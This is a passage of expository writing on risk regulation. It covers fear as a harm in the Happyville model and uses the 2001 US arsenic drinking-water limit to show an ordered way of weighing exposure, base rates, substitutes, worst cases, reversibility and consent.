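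Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser have argued that fear is a harm, even when exaggerated. Frightened people sleep badly, avoid things they enjoy and may take up more dangerous alternatives. If a government can reduce fear cheaply, it should count the relief as a benefit. It should usually try informing people first, since that costs little and doesn't endorse their mistake.

In *Regulation in Happyville*, Salanié and Treich (2009) found a related reason to clean the water. They compared a populist director, who goes by the residents' beliefs, with a paternalistic one, who goes by his own. Even the paternalist may choose the cleanup, because he must consider how the residents will respond. For example, if 1,000 residents would otherwise each spend $500 a year on bottled water, a plant that cost $300,000 a year would save the town $200,000 a year, even if it prevented no cases of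 cancer.

This argument works only if the plant reassures people. Happyville's residents distrust officials, so they might not believe the plant worked, or might take it as proof that the water had been dangerous all along. A government that regularly paid to calm unfounded fears would also give campaigners and filter companies a reason to spread them. Relief from fear is therefore a better argument for a cheap measure that officials can easily reverse than for a large permanent programme.

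### What to ask, and in what order

Officials can avoid some of these difficulties by starting with questions of fact. In 2001 the US government considered cutting the legal limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Arsenic causes cancer, but scientists disagreed about how dangerous it was at low levels.

The government should first consider how many people are exposed. About 13 million Americans, a small part of the population, got their water from systems that would have to reduce their arsenic. The government should then estimate the base rate. No one could count deaths from arsenic directly, as is also true of air pollution, but Sunstein gives estimates that the stricter limit would save between 5 and 112 lives a year. That is between 0.4 and 9 micromorts a year for each person exposed, and the high end is about as dangerous as two skydives a year.

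Officials then need to know what people would do instead. The head of the EPA warned that the cost of treatment had already forced some water companies to close, leaving their customers to dig wells that contained even more arsenic. The money could also be spent on other things. The stricter limit would cost more than $200 million a year, so if saving a life is valued at $7.9 million, the limit would need to save about 25 people a year to be worthwhile, not counting any illness it prevented.

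The question about the worst case comes after the one about substitutes because each option has its own worst case. For the old limit, it was more than 100 deaths a year, which is serious but far from ruin, so officials could sensibly compare averages. If an option could realistically end civilisation, its worst case would matter much more than the answers to the earlier questions.

How long to wait for better evidence depends partly on whether a decision can be reversed. The government could relax a strict arsenic limit later, although towns wouldn't get back what they had spent on equipment. It couldn't undo cancers that people developed while it waited, which favours acting early. With a modified organism that might spread in the wild, waiting keeps more options open, but people who need the organism have to go without it in the meantime.

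Consent comes last because people can't properly consent until they know what they are agreeing to. Most people don't choose what is in their tap water, which is a reason to protect them even from a fairly small risk. But households in small towns would pay the most for the stricter limit, since they have fewer neighbours to share the cost of a treatment plant. Some might prefer to keep the old limit and spend the money on a clinic.
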